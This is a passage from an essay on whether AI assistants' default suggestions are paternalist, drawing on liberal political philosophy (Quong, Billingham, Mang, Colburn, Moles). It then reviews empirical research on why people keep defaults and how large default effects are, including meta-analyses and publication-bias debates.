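Quong's second objection is that state promotion is nearly always paternalist. If everyone already has a fair share of money, people who value opera can buy tickets. If the state thinks they won't buy enough, it must think they fail to see what is good for them or lack the willpower to act on it. Quong argues that nearly every case for promotion depends on such a judgement.

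Quong defines help as paternalist when it is "motivated by a negative judgment about B's ability" to manage well, where B is the person being helped. He thinks such acts are presumptively wrong because they deny people's standing as citizens who can form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. The presumption can be outweighed, but anyone defending such an act has to show that it is.

This definition does not require force. In one of Quong's examples, which Billingham retells about himself, a girlfriend offers to take her boyfriend to his favourite restaurant if he finishes his conference paper, because she expects him to watch football otherwise. He can turn down the dinner and watch the match, but she has still treated him as someone who can't be trusted to decide how to spend his afternoon. If Quong is right, pointing out that users can override a default is no defence against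 the charge of paternalism.

Kramer tried to show that promotion involves no such judgement. A shopkeeper who lowers her prices thinks about what customers are disposed to buy, and nobody calls her paternalist. I think Billingham is right to reply that the shopkeeper is pursuing her own good, not theirs. Likewise, a company that makes its assistant chatty to keep subscribers isn't being paternalist, though users may have other complaints. But a company that makes its assistant give hints because it thinks students will otherwise deprive themselves of an education is paternalist on Quong's definition, however good its intentions.

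#### Goods that people cannot buy for themselves

Quong allows an exception for public goods, which markets undersupply even when everyone chooses well. The state can provide one without thinking badly of anybody. Quong believes few of the goods perfectionists care about are public goods, since a theatre, for example, can charge at the door. Kramer's better argument is that more of these goods are public than Quong admits. He imagines a free public festival meant to build fellowship among citizens. If people bought tickets, they would meet as customers, and the fellowship would be lost. Billingham thinks museums, parks and sporting excellence may similarly benefit people who never pay to enjoy them, and he counts having a wide range of options as itself a public good.

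This defence could apply to some defaults. Suppose an assistant mentions the best evidence on the other side whenever someone asks for help with a political post. The company might do this because public debate goes better when most people have heard the opposing case, rather than because it thinks the user reasons badly. Each user gains little from her own extra reading but a good deal from everybody else's. The defence is strained for the default that leans towards family. Moles observes that a government worried about a falling birth rate might have such a reason to encourage family life, but the company in the example doesn't have that worry.

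#### Paternalism that protects autonomy

The other line of reply, for which Billingham draws on the philosopher Chris Mills, accepts that promotion is paternalist but denies that this is always bad. Quong bases his explanation of what is wrong with paternalism on Rawls's picture of citizens. Someone who cares chiefly about autonomy will explain the wrong differently, and will not object to paternalism that protects people's ability to run their own lives. Quong objects that this view does not condemn all paternalism and that it relies on a contested ideal of autonomy. He assumes that all paternalism is presumptively wrong and that political principles must avoid contested ideals, but the other side denies both claims. Sládeček (2024), in *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?*, also defends the autonomy view, and argues that it would permit only weak interventions within strict limits.

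Giving a student hints fits this reply quite well. If she never learns to work a problem, fewer courses and careers will be open to her. She can still ask for the full solution, which matters because it keeps the intervention weak. Leaning towards family, however, doesn't protect anyone's ability to run his own life, and it may weaken that ability in a young man whose parents have always decided things for him.

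#### Who counts as reasonable

Quong's third objection concerns legitimacy. He argues that even a good policy needs some further ground before the state may impose duties on people and enforce them. The reply that nobody is forced helps against this objection, which applies less to defaults than to most of what governments do. A user who asks for chicken instead of the default chickpeas has broken no rule, and nobody will enforce the default.

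Billingham's larger conclusion concerns the word "reasonably" in the second premise of the charge. Quong requires policies to be acceptable to the citizens of an ideal liberal society, not to actual citizens, who include bigots and cranks. He builds certain commitments to freedom and equality into that ideal. Billingham argues that perfectionists can do the same and also build in some judgements about the good life. He finds nothing in Quong's book to show that Quong's imagined citizens are the right ones. If Billingham is right, perfectionists can also claim that their policies are justified to every reasonable person.

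I think this works better as an objection to Quong than as guidance for anyone who sets a default. A company could decide that reasonable users care about chickens, then say that every reasonable user would accept the chickpeas. It could tell the man who wanted a roast that he would accept them too if he were reasonable. Billingham recognizes that there may be no way to choose between rival accounts of who is reasonable, and calls this potentially fatal to Quong's whole approach.

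### Judgements that hold for most people

Mang defends a more modest perfectionism, which is meant to avoid this dispute by relying on judgements that hardly anyone would contest. It builds on earlier work by the philosophers Joseph Chan and Simon Caney, who proposed that a state may appeal to claims such as that friendship and courage are part of a good life, or that addiction to hard drugs is seriously harmful, as long as it does not rank good things against one another.

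Even plain claims have exceptions. A hermit may be better off alone, and Mang allows that some rock musicians and novelists may have done their best work on hard drugs. He therefore qualifies the claims. He thinks everyone, hermits included, should accept beyond reasonable doubt that "human relationships contribute to the good life of most, if not all, people". This is a claim about what is good for people, so a survey in which most of them disagreed would not refute it. His evidence is everyday experience: company relieves boredom and low spirits, good news is better shared, and people get through hard projects with help from those who care about them.

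Exceptions remain a problem for a government, because a policy usually applies to everyone. Quong presses this point, and Mang replies that the state should support many valuable ways of life together, without directly coercing anybody, so that no single policy has to suit every citizen. A default handles exceptions more easily, because it sets a rule for most people and lets the rest opt out, which closely matches the qualifier "most, if not all". The rule on real-world ties that OpenAI made impossible for users to change in 2025 is therefore harder to defend than a default with the same content would be, since the judgement behind it is probably true of most people but the hermit can't opt out.

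These judgements support very little. Relationships are good for most people, but it does not follow that this man should turn down this job. He presumably knows that he loves his sister. He has to decide how much that counts against the work, the money and the chance to live somewhere new, and Mang's judgements do not rank such things. They would justify an assistant that mentions family among the considerations, but not one that favours it. Gaus's smokers disagreed in the same way, since they all valued health but weighed it differently.

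Recipes raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A short reply often has room for only one dish, so the model has to prioritize health, cost, taste or animal welfare. It can vary its suggestions over time, offering lentils one day and chicken the next, which would resemble Mang's support for many ways of life. That would not satisfy people who want plant-based defaults for the animals' sake.

### Autonomy as the ground of the charge

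Colburn thinks the liberal can still object to perfectionism on the basis of autonomy. He accepts that this makes autonomy a favoured value. He thinks promoting autonomy and staying out of everything else is as close as anyone can consistently get to promoting nothing. Quong replies that every perfectionist promotes some values and stays out of the rest, so Colburn is a perfectionist who promotes few values. The label seems fair, but promoting few values leaves users much more room than promoting many.

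Colburn adds a condition about responsibility to Raz's account of autonomy. He proposes that a life is autonomous to the extent that it goes the way the person has decided it should and she is responsible for its going that way. A life that turned out well by luck, or because a kind manager arranged it, would not qualify. Colburn distinguishes two senses of responsibility. In the first, a person is responsible for a result if it happened because of what she freely and intentionally did, and would not have happened if she had acted otherwise. In the second, she is responsible if it is right to hold her to the consequences, with praise, blame or burdens. Coercion always reduces her responsibility in at least one of these senses, so someone committed to autonomy always has a reason to reject coercing people for their own good.

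He leaves open whether persuasion, subsidy and manipulation also reduce responsibility, and says that the perfectionist's case now depends on the answer. His two senses of responsibility can be applied to defaults. The woman who reads the curry recipe, likes it and cooks it is responsible for her dinner, because she acted freely and intentionally and would have had chicken if she had asked for it. An employee who never noticed the pension form did nothing intentional to set her contribution rate, so it would be odd to praise her for saving.

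The man with the job offer falls somewhere between them. He thinks the decision over and makes it himself, but holding people to the consequences of a choice sometimes requires that they knew what they were getting into. Colburn cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen on workers who accept dangerous jobs. They may have chosen freely, but they still should not bear the whole cost of an injury if nobody told them the risks. If the man stays home on advice that he took to be even-handed, and regrets it, some of the responsibility seems to belong to whoever tilted the advice. More of it would be his if the assistant had told him about the tilt. So on Colburn's view, disclosure can matter as much as the freedom to override a default, and even a default that is very easy to override can fall short without it.

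Colburn also mentions the worry that influences of this sort may affect a person's sense of what is worth wanting. Dinner suggestions seldom have that effect, but advice about whether to leave one's family might, especially if the person returns to the assistant every evening for a month.

### Whom a default insults

Moles is also an anti-perfectionist, but he distinguishes two complaints that Quong's objection could contain and concludes that nudges do not insult people.

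In Moles's example, Ana and Karl are going out drinking. If Ana takes Karl's phone so that he won't make calls he will regret, but keeps her own, she treats him as less capable than she is. If she leaves both phones at home, she claims no superiority but still doubts that Karl can control himself. Moles thinks the complaint about superiority has more force, and that a nudger can avoid it if her reason for nudging is that people in this situation, herself included, often make mistakes.

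The remaining complaint is that any doubt about someone's self-control is disrespectful. Quong could accept all the evidence of human error and still insist that we owe it to people to treat them as competent. Moles replies that equal standing depends on a minimum capacity to run one's own life, and everyone above that minimum has the same standing. This doesn't require us to pretend that people are perfectly efficient. He says a judgement about how human minds work in general "only involves a negative judgment on a species-wide feature", so it doesn't slight any particular person. He admits that researchers would have to test whether nudges damage self-respect.

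Turner (2023), in *Paternalism at a distance*, goes further and argues that the state has an advantage over friends and neighbours here because it acts from a distance. He also warns that governments must reassure people that the judgement "that they can do better for them" doesn't hide a belief that governments are better than the people they govern. The warning may also apply to AI companies, since a reply that explains at length why the user should eat lentils can easily convey a similar belief.

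Moles's defence works well for a default that treats everyone alike. If an assistant first offers a hint to everyone who pastes in a calculus problem, a professor gets the same hint as a schoolboy, and neither has much reason to feel singled out. A default that the company tailors to one user based on her history is harder to defend this way, because it reflects a judgement about her.

The defence also covers less than it may seem to, because Moles is talking about mistakes over means. People who want a pension forget the form, and people who want to eat less sugar reach for what is at eye level. Psychologists have good evidence that such slips are common, but no comparable evidence that people who move abroad for work are mistaken about what matters in life. A company that sets a default in favour of family is judging those people's ends, so Moles's answer does not justify that default.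 The answer is hardly needed when the company makes chickpeas the default for the animals' sake, since it isn't claiming to know the user's good better than she does. She may still feel that the company is claiming to know her duties better, which can be just as annoying.

### What the reply assumes about users

Nothing about how people actually behave would settle the objection to the company's reasons. The objection to force is different. To meet it, someone who defends a default by saying that nobody is forced needs three factual claims to be true:

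- **Overriding is easy.** The user has to be able to find out that there is a default, know what to say to change it, and get the change she asked for without having to repeat herself every week.
- **People who disagree do override.** If most of those who wanted chicken end up cooking chickpeas because chickpeas were what came up, they were free to choose and the company still largely decided what they ate.
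- **The default does not bypass their reasoning.** A user who keeps a default because she considered it and didn't mind is in a different position from one who kept it because nothing ever prompted her to think about it.

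## Why people keep a default

A user who gets a chickpea recipe and cooks it may have liked the sound of it, wanted chicken but not bothered to ask, or never thought of chicken. A company's records would look the same in all three cases, so they can't show whether she kept the default because it suited her. Psychologists and economists have tried to tell such cases apart, mostly by studying savings, insurance and charitable giving. The main causes they have tested are the effort of changing, putting it off, inattention, taking the default as advice, and treating it as something one already owns.

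### Effort

Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011) point out in *Partitioning Default Effects* that changing a default can take effort in two ways. People have to fill in the form or find the menu, and they have to work out what they want instead.

Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, studied both kinds of effort among 949 employees of Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. A lottery set each employee's default contribution to a new savings account at either 5 percent of salary or zero. Anyone could change the rate with a text message to the human resources department. Two months later, employees who had started at 5 percent were 40 percentage points more likely to be saving than those who had started at zero. The effort of sending a text message can hardly explain a gap this large.

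Deciding on a rate seems to have been the harder part. The researchers gave some employees a financial consultation that included working out how much they would save at different rates. Of the 469 employees in this group, 54 changed their rate, compared with 6 of the 224 who got a text message reminding them how to change it. The consultation also let people switch on the spot, so it may have worked partly because they had no reason to wait. Even so, nearly nine in ten employees in the consultation group kept their existing rate.

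In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) examined whether effort helps explain the influence of defaults across 58 datasets. Two trained raters judged how much easier each default's design made staying than switching, but their ratings did not predict how strongly the default influenced people. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because experimenters seldom vary the effort of opting out. Governments sometimes do. Chile, for example, used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

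### Postponement

A small effort can have a large effect if people keep putting it off. Suppose a user wants to save an instruction telling her assistant that she eats meat. Finding the menu and wording the instruction take a one-time effort *c*. From the next day on, she gains *b* a day because she no longer has to correct its recipes. She also gives less weight to anything after today, multiplying all later effort and gains by β (beta), a number below 1. If β is 0.7, she counts an hour of tedium tomorrow as 70 percent as bad as an hour today.

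If she acts today, she pays the full *c*. If she acts tomorrow, the cost feels like only β*c*, but she loses one day's gain, which she counts as β*b*. A user who expects to switch tomorrow will therefore wait whenever

*c*(1 − β) > β*b*.

If *c* is 3, *b* is 0.5 and β is 0.7, waiting a day saves her 0.9 and loses her 0.35, so she waits. The next day the numbers are the same, so she waits again. After thirty days she has given up gains worth 15, five times *c*, to avoid the job. She would have preferred doing the job at once to never doing it, since even at 70 percent those gains are worth 10.5 to her. But she never thought that was the choice, because each day she believed she would do the job tomorrow.

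Blumenstock and colleagues use a model of this kind, which they credit to the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In their model, only people who fail to foresee their own impatience keep waiting like this. With the numbers above, a user who foresaw hers would wait two days at most, because a three-day delay would lose her 1.05 to save 0.9. A user who didn't foresee it would stop waiting if the effort were modestly lower. If *c* were 1, waiting would lose her 0.35 to save only 0.3, so she would save the instruction today. So a default can pass Sunstein and Thaler's test of "little or no burden" and someone may still keep it for months.

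The Afghan results fit this account. Blumenstock and colleagues measured how strongly each employee favoured the present, partly with a real task that employees could put off. Those who favoured the present more were more likely to keep their default. This is a correlation, since researchers can't randomly assign impatience. They also followed 161 employees who started with a contribution of zero and got no company match. Only one began saving in the first two pay periods. When the six-month trial ended and everyone had to make an active choice, about a third of this group chose to save, still with no match. Some may have changed their minds after watching colleagues' balances grow, but it seems unlikely that all did.

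### Inattention

Other people keep a default because they never form an intention to change it. The best evidence comes from *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2023), which examines Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug insurance programme for older people. When certain plans stop being free to people on low incomes, the government moves those people to a randomly chosen plan unless they pick one themselves. Some end up in a plan that covers nearly all their medicines, and others in one that covers few of them.

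People given their worst-fitting plan were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to choose for themselves than people given their best, even though they had more to gain by leaving. A bad plan had real effects: people whose new plan was among the worst available for them cut their use of medicines by 12.6 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for people with better-fitting plans. If effort were what kept people in place, those with a bad plan would be much more likely to leave. For effort to explain the small difference, choosing a plan would have to cost 3.4 percent of people nothing and 92.4 percent of them more than $1,040 each. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues find that implausible, though they can't rule it out.

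They also looked at people who faced such a reassignment more than once. About a quarter chose for themselves on some occasions and not on others, roughly six times as many as the effort explanation predicts. They conclude that people mostly choose when a passing event draws their attention to the choice or gives them information, and that these events have little to do with the stakes. They inferred this from behaviour, as nobody observed what the patients were paying attention to.

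Inattention explained much less of why people kept the default in Afghanistan, where the company texted every employee on payday to say how much had gone into savings. Further reminders changed almost nothing, presumably because the employees already knew they were saving.

### Reading the default as advice

People may also keep a default because they think somebody sensible chose it. *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. Participants asked to play the policymaker were more likely to make donation the default if they were willing to donate their own organs. Other participants were told only which default a policymaker had picked, and they inferred from it what the policymaker thought people ought to do.

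*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a preregistered replication with 602 Americans, repeated three of the four experiments and got the same results. It also added a condition in which the policymaker set no default. Participants thought having no default was more like a default of not enrolling than a default of enrolling. With recipes, people may similarly see a default of chickpeas as a message but not see a default of chicken as a policy at all.

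These findings show that people read defaults as advice, but not how often they keep a default for that reason. A better clue comes from work by David Tannenbaum and others, cited by Jachimowicz and colleagues, in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) also lists a study in which default product settings backfired among sceptical shoppers. In the 58 sets of data, defaults whose design suggested a recommendation had larger effects too, although this evidence relies on two raters' guesses about what participants would have thought.

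### Treating the default as already owned

People tend to value a thing more once they own it, and Dinner and colleagues tested whether a default can have this effect before anyone has accepted it. They asked people to imagine that a contractor had renovated their home and fitted 18 light bulbs, which were either incandescent bulbs costing $9 or energy-saving bulbs costing $54. The contractor offered to exchange the bulbs without charging for labour. In the first experiment, 44 percent of participants chose incandescent bulbs when those were already fitted, compared with 20 percent when the energy-saving bulbs were.

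Participants also wrote down their thoughts about the choice. They tended to think of points in favour of the installed bulb earlier, and they thought of more of them. Dinner and colleagues' explanation is that someone who already has a thing first asks why she should keep it, and recalling those reasons makes it harder to recall reasons for the alternative.

To test this, they told participants in another experiment which reasons to list first. The default made a difference of 39 percentage points when people began with the case for the installed bulb, but only 7 points when they began with the case for the other bulb, and that smaller difference could easily have been chance. This is good evidence that the order of people's thoughts can produce a default effect. But the choice was imaginary, and with only 126 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect that remained when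 the order was reversed. Participants' reports of whether they had followed the contractor's apparent wishes did not predict their choices, though people don't always know, or admit, that they have done so.

Living with a default can change what people want. At the end of the Afghan trial, half of the employees who had started at 5 percent chose to go on saving, compared with 40 percent of those who had started at zero. The savers had also become less likely to say that they couldn't afford to save. Some of them had probably been wrong about that and learned by saving that they could.

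### Two seconds to decide

White and colleagues suspected that many default effects occur because people decide in a hurry. They gave participants a ten-cent bonus and asked whether they wanted to donate it to a charity. By default, half the participants donated the money and the other half kept it. In some experiments, the researchers gave part of each group only two seconds to answer.

Across all of White and colleagues' studies, 78 percent of hurried participants donated when donating was the default and 33 percent when it wasn't. Among people with more time, the figures were 61 and 51 percent. That gap was so small that it was reliable only when they pooled the studies. In the largest study, a preregistered experiment with 637 American adults, 66 percent of those with unlimited time donated under one default and 64 percent under the other.

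The two-second condition is rather artificial. The page moved on after two seconds, so anyone still reading got the default without having decided anything. The default also had more influence on people who hadn't heard about the limit. White and colleagues think that those who knew about it corrected for the pressure, but they may just have been ready to click in time. Ten cents is also a small sum to think hard about, even without a time limit.

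More time to choose does not always weaken a default. The Afghan employees had months, and the default still influenced them. In a second light-bulb experiment, people took 43 seconds on average to choose, and the slower half kept the default about as often as the faster half. Time spent thinking about the choice probably matters more than time available, since an employee with six weeks to return a form may spend less than two seconds thinking about it.

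### Why the cause matters

Some users keep a default because they take it as advice. They are responding to a reason, and they can ask who gave the advice and why, then change their minds if they dislike the answer. Users who never noticed the default have not responded to any reason, so the company that set it can't claim that they agreed, whether or not it manipulated them.

A user who decides that changing a default isn't worth the trouble also has a reason to keep it, if the trouble is real. A user who keeps postponing the change is in a worse position, because she has already judged that the default is wrong for her. Under Thaler and Sunstein's standard, "as judged by themselves", her judgment counts against the default, however long she keeps it.

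That standard gives no clear answer when people treat the default as their own. The homeowner with incandescent bulbs has good reasons to keep them, and would have had good reasons to keep the other bulbs if those had been the default. Dinner and colleagues conclude that whoever sets such a default has to predict which option will serve people better once they experience it. When people keep a default because they take it as advice, Dinner and colleagues suggest either endorsing it openly or saying that it isn't a recommendation. When people keep it to avoid effort, they would reduce the effort and set the default to whatever people would choose if there were none.

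A company might argue that users who minded a default would have changed it. This is fair if users keep the default only to avoid the effort of changing it, since people wouldn't accept a large loss to avoid a small chore. The argument fails if users aren't paying attention. The Medicare patients, for example, kept their default plans even though they went without medicines.

### Which causes are likely in a chat

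In all these experiments, somebody told people they had a choice. The contractor asked about the bulbs, and the government wrote to the patients. Someone who asks an assistant for a quick dinner gets one recipe and isn't shown an alternative, so inattention is probably a stronger reason for keeping the default in a chat than it was in the experiments.

Advice is probably just as important. This user asked for a recommendation and got one, whereas an employee has to infer that a pension default is a recommendation.

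Effort and postponement should matter less when a user is changing a single reply. Typing "with chicken, please" takes a few seconds and gets her the recipe she wants that evening, so she has no reason to put it off. They matter more when she wants to save an instruction for future recipes, which she may put off for months while she corrects recipes one at a time.

Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* suggests that defaults sway people more when their preferences are weak, as most people's are about search engines, and less on subjects such as the environment, where many have strong and opposing views. A committed meat-eater given a plant-based default will probably ask for meat, so the default would mostly change the dinners of people who don't much mind.

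The man with the job offer cares a great deal about the decision, and he may think about it for weeks. That protects him from the kind of default people accept in two seconds, but perhaps not from the kind that Dinner and colleagues found. An assistant's reply lists reasons in a certain order. If it starts with his parents and his sister, he may think of more reasons to stay and have more trouble thinking of reasons to go. He could ask the assistant to start with the reasons to go, which might help as it did with the light bulbs, but he would have to suspect that the order mattered.

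## How many people keep a default

The share of people who keep a default has ranged from more than nine in ten to fewer than three in ten. Researchers measure either this share or the default effect, which is how much the outcome changes when the default changes. A default that nearly everyone keeps may have almost no effect if most people would have chosen that option anyway.

### Pensions and organ donation

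The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea made pensions the standard example with *The Power of Suggestion* (2001). They studied a large American company that had begun to enrol new employees in its 401(k), an employer-run retirement savings plan, unless they opted out. Among employees who joined in the year after the change, 86 percent were in the plan, compared with 49 percent of those who joined in the year before and had to sign up. Many of the newer employees also kept the contribution rate and the fund that the company had picked. Few earlier employees had chosen that combination, so it is unlikely that all the newer ones kept it because they preferred it.

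Some employees who have to sign up for a retirement plan do so late. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* charts saving among workers hired before automatic enrolment began. About 25 percent were saving after one month, 55 percent after two months and 80 percent by the twentieth month. The gap in participation between automatic and voluntary enrolment can therefore be much smaller after two years than in the first few weeks.

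Organ donation is a more extreme case, made famous by the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003). According to a summary by Jachimowicz and colleagues, donor rates were in the high nineties in countries that count people as donors unless they object, and only in the tens where people must sign up. These figures are little guide to what people want, because someone who has never heard of the register counts as a donor under the first system and a non-donor under the second.

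Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment that asked people to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. When the state treated newcomers as donors unless they opted out, 82 percent agreed to donate. When newcomers had to opt in, 42 percent did. In a third group, which had to choose without a default, 79 percent agreed. Because the move was imaginary, the experiment can't show how many people would keep either default on a real form.

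### The average across 58 datasets

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, from studies that compared an opt-out design with an opt-in one. More than half of those people came from a single dataset, and the smallest had 51 people. The average default effect was *d* = 0.68, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83.

The effect size *d*, or Cohen's *d*, expresses the difference between two groups' averages as a multiple of the standard deviation, which describes how widely individuals vary around their group's average. Suppose donations to a charity have a standard deviation of £10. If people give £6.80 more on average when a generous donation is the default, *d* is 0.68.

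A yes-or-no choice has no amounts to average, so Jachimowicz and colleagues converted percentages into *d* with an arcsine transformation. In its usual form, if a share *p*₁ of people end up with an option when it is the default and a share *p*₂ when it isn't,

*d* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂.

The difference between Johnson and Goldstein's 82 and 42 percent corresponds to a *d* of about 0.86. A *d* of 0.68 would raise an option's share from a third to two thirds, or from 5 to 29 percent. Across the 38 datasets with yes-or-no choices, the average rise was 27 percentage points, which is large for such a cheap intervention. By comparison, Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an average *d* of 0.23 for healthy-eating nudges such as smaller plates.

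The results also varied widely. In 46 datasets the default had a clear effect in the expected direction, in ten it had no clear effect, and in two it backfired. Chance differences between samples would explain only about 2 percent of the variation, so most of it reflects real differences between the studies. The effect of a new default may therefore differ considerably from the average of 0.68.

Jachimowicz and colleagues could explain only a little of this variation. Defaults had larger effects on purchases and apparently smaller ones on environmental choices, though the latter result weakened in one of their checks. Effects were also larger where the default seemed to be the status quo. The setting (laboratory or ordinary life), the use of real money, and whether the choice mainly benefited the chooser or other people made no reliable difference. After they accounted for these factors,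 more than 90 percent of the variation still reflected differences between studies rather than chance.

These findings are hard to apply to a plant-based default. In a supermarket's app, such a default concerns both a purchase and the environment, and the findings link one of those features to more people keeping a default and the other to fewer.

### Results that nobody published

The average effect in published studies will be too high if studies that found nothing were never published. Suppose twenty teams test a useless nudge on small groups. One of them will probably find an impressive effect by luck. If only that team publishes, readers will think the nudge works. This is called publication bias, and it can happen without anyone being dishonest.

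Jachimowicz and colleagues checked whether default studies with unimpressive results were missing from the evidence. Small studies need large effects to get a clear result, so if the unimpressive ones were missing, the remaining small studies should show unusually large effects. The researchers found no such pattern. One method suggested that eight studies with *larger* effects were missing, and including estimates for them raised the average effect to 0.80. The researchers advise caution because these tests can mislead when results vary this much.

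Nudges as a whole have fared much worse under similar scrutiny. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) combined more than 200 studies of choice architecture with over two million participants. After correcting some of the data, they found an average effect of *d* = 0.43. Changes to the structure of a choice, a group that includes defaults, had the largest average effect.

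In a published reply, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data. They averaged over many statistical models of how results might go missing, giving more weight to models that predicted the data well. The overall average fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they used only the most precise result from each study. The correction did not affect every kind of nudge equally, as these estimates from Maier and colleagues show:

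| Kind of nudge | *d* before correction | *d* after correction, all results | *d* after correction, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.12) |

For information nudges, the results were at least ten times as likely if the average effect was zero as if it wasn't. For structure nudges, the group that includes defaults, the results were about equally likely either way when Maier and colleagues used all of them, and about three times as likely under a real effect when they used the most precise ones. So despite its title, the reply doesn't settle whether the average effect of structure nudges is zero. It also doesn't estimate the effect of defaults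 separately.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) replied to Mertens and colleagues in the same journal with *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. They tried three other corrections and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They named defaults as an exception to their title's claim, but their evidence was the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so the exception adds no independent support.

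#### Whether the averages mean anything

Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, object to averaging such different studies. They read the most extreme studies in the collection. The largest effect on food choices, a *d* of 3.08, came from a study in which a cafeteria secretly served 50% larger portions of pasta and customers ate more of it. Barbara Rolls, whose laboratory ran the study, told them that it involved no nudging.

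Simmons and colleagues also suggest that research on defaults may have the opposite of publication bias. Researchers already know that defaults can have large effects, so many may not bother to run another study to confirm it. This is speculation, but it would fit the eight missing studies with larger effects.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging? 43* (September 2026) raises a more technical objection, that both replies used models in which the true effects of different nudges follow a symmetrical bell curve. About 91 percent of the reported effects are positive. If the curve is centred near zero, a great many nudges must have backfired without being reported. But perhaps most nudges do very little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. That would produce similar data without any unreported failures, and the data alone can't show which account is right.

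When Replication Index analysed only the positive results, with a method that doesn't assume a bell curve, the average was 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. This average is useful, but it covers only nudges that worked, and a company choosing a nudge doesn't know beforehand whether it will be one of them.

Other recent work has not settled the matter. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) also accounts for p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until a result looks statistically significant. This approach gives an average of 0.17 across 328 of the nudge studies, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to about the figure Mertens and colleagues first reported.

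*Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies. The average effect was 0.27, but it fell to almost nothing after a correction for small studies, though the correction may have been too severe. Structural nudges averaged 0.40 and informational ones 0.23, a difference that could be due to chance.

Overall, defaults seem stronger than other nudges, and studies of them show less sign of publication bias. There is good evidence that defaults have some effect, but considerably weaker evidence that the typical effect is as large as 0.68, because that estimate depends on one collection of very different studies and on bias tests that the collection's compilers distrust.

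### Government trials

Researchers can avoid publication bias by including every trial, whatever its result. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) covers all 126 randomised trials run by two of the largest American nudge units, teams that test nudges for public bodies. The trials involved more than 23 million people. The nudges raised the rate of the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals. Publication bias accounts for an estimated 60 to 70 percent of the difference.

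The academic figure also depends heavily on a few studies. Data Colada, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn's blog, singles out one in which telling shoppers that organic and ordinary bananas cost the same supposedly raised the organic share from 25 to 76 percent. The researchers hadn't randomly assigned shoppers to hear this. Without that paper, the academic average drops from 8.7 points to 6.4.

DellaVigna and Linos's comparison doesn't show that the effects of defaults also shrink to a sixth of their published size when governments use them. The nudge units had tested changes of default in only one trial, which the comparison excluded. The other trials mostly changed letters and messages, for example by simplifying them or adding a reminder. Maier and colleagues also found little or no effect from reminders and letters.

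DellaVigna and Linos also used a stricter definition of a default than some other researchers. They would not count a flu jab appointment that a clinic books without asking the patient, though the clinic might call it a default appointment, because a patient who does nothing still doesn't get the jab.

By that standard, a suggested recipe is closer to the flu appointment than to a pension. Pension contributions leave an employee's pay automatically, but someone has to cook the chickpea curry. Pension figures may therefore overstate how much an assistant's default would change what people eat, even if few users ask for a different recipe.

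### Automatic saving after several years

Even in pensions, the effect of a default shrinks over time. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine American firms that introduced automatic saving between 2005 and 2011. Some enrolled new employees by default, some raised contributions every year by default, and some did both. The study compared 62,430 employees who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before.

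For each employee, the researchers calculated the constant saving rate that would have produced the retirement money left from that job after any withdrawals on leaving. By this measure, the policies raised saving by 0.6 percent of income. A less complete calculation, which projected the first year's contributions forward and used older assumptions about how many people accept yearly increases, would have given an estimate of 2.6 percent.

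The drop had several causes. Employees without automatic enrolment raised their own contributions over time and closed much of the gap. Many people changed jobs, often before they had the right to keep their employer's full contribution. Those who left cashed out 42 percent of the money in their accounts. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample of firms might give a very different estimate, but data from much larger groups of savers show the same kinds of loss.

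Many employees overrode the default of yearly contribution increases. An earlier study reported that about 85 percent of employees accepted default increases, but for most of the plans it could count as refusing only those who opted out before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues checked whether contributions went up. Across 21 firms, 43 percent of employees accepted the default on the first date an increase was due, 36 percent on the second and 29 percent on the third.

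Acceptance was higher, at 60 to 63 percent, in plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company. Choi and colleagues suggest that employees in their own sample may have noticed each increase more. That would fit the Medicare finding that people tend to act when something draws their attention to the choice.

So people override defaults in large numbers, at least when a default takes a little more of their pay every year. This supports the argument that the freedom to override is real. The small long-run effect on saving is weaker evidence for it, because much of the reduction came from people changing jobs and spending the money. Someone who cashes out her pension when she leaves a firm undoes the default's effect, but she may never have objected to being in the plan.

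### What a high rate can hide

Johnson and Goldstein's experiment provides an estimate of how many people go along with a default. If the groups were similar and nobody chose an option just to defy the default, the 42 percent who agreed to donate under opt-in would also have agreed under opt-out, and the 18 percent who refused under opt-out would also have refused under opt-in. The remaining 40 percent would have kept whichever default they got.

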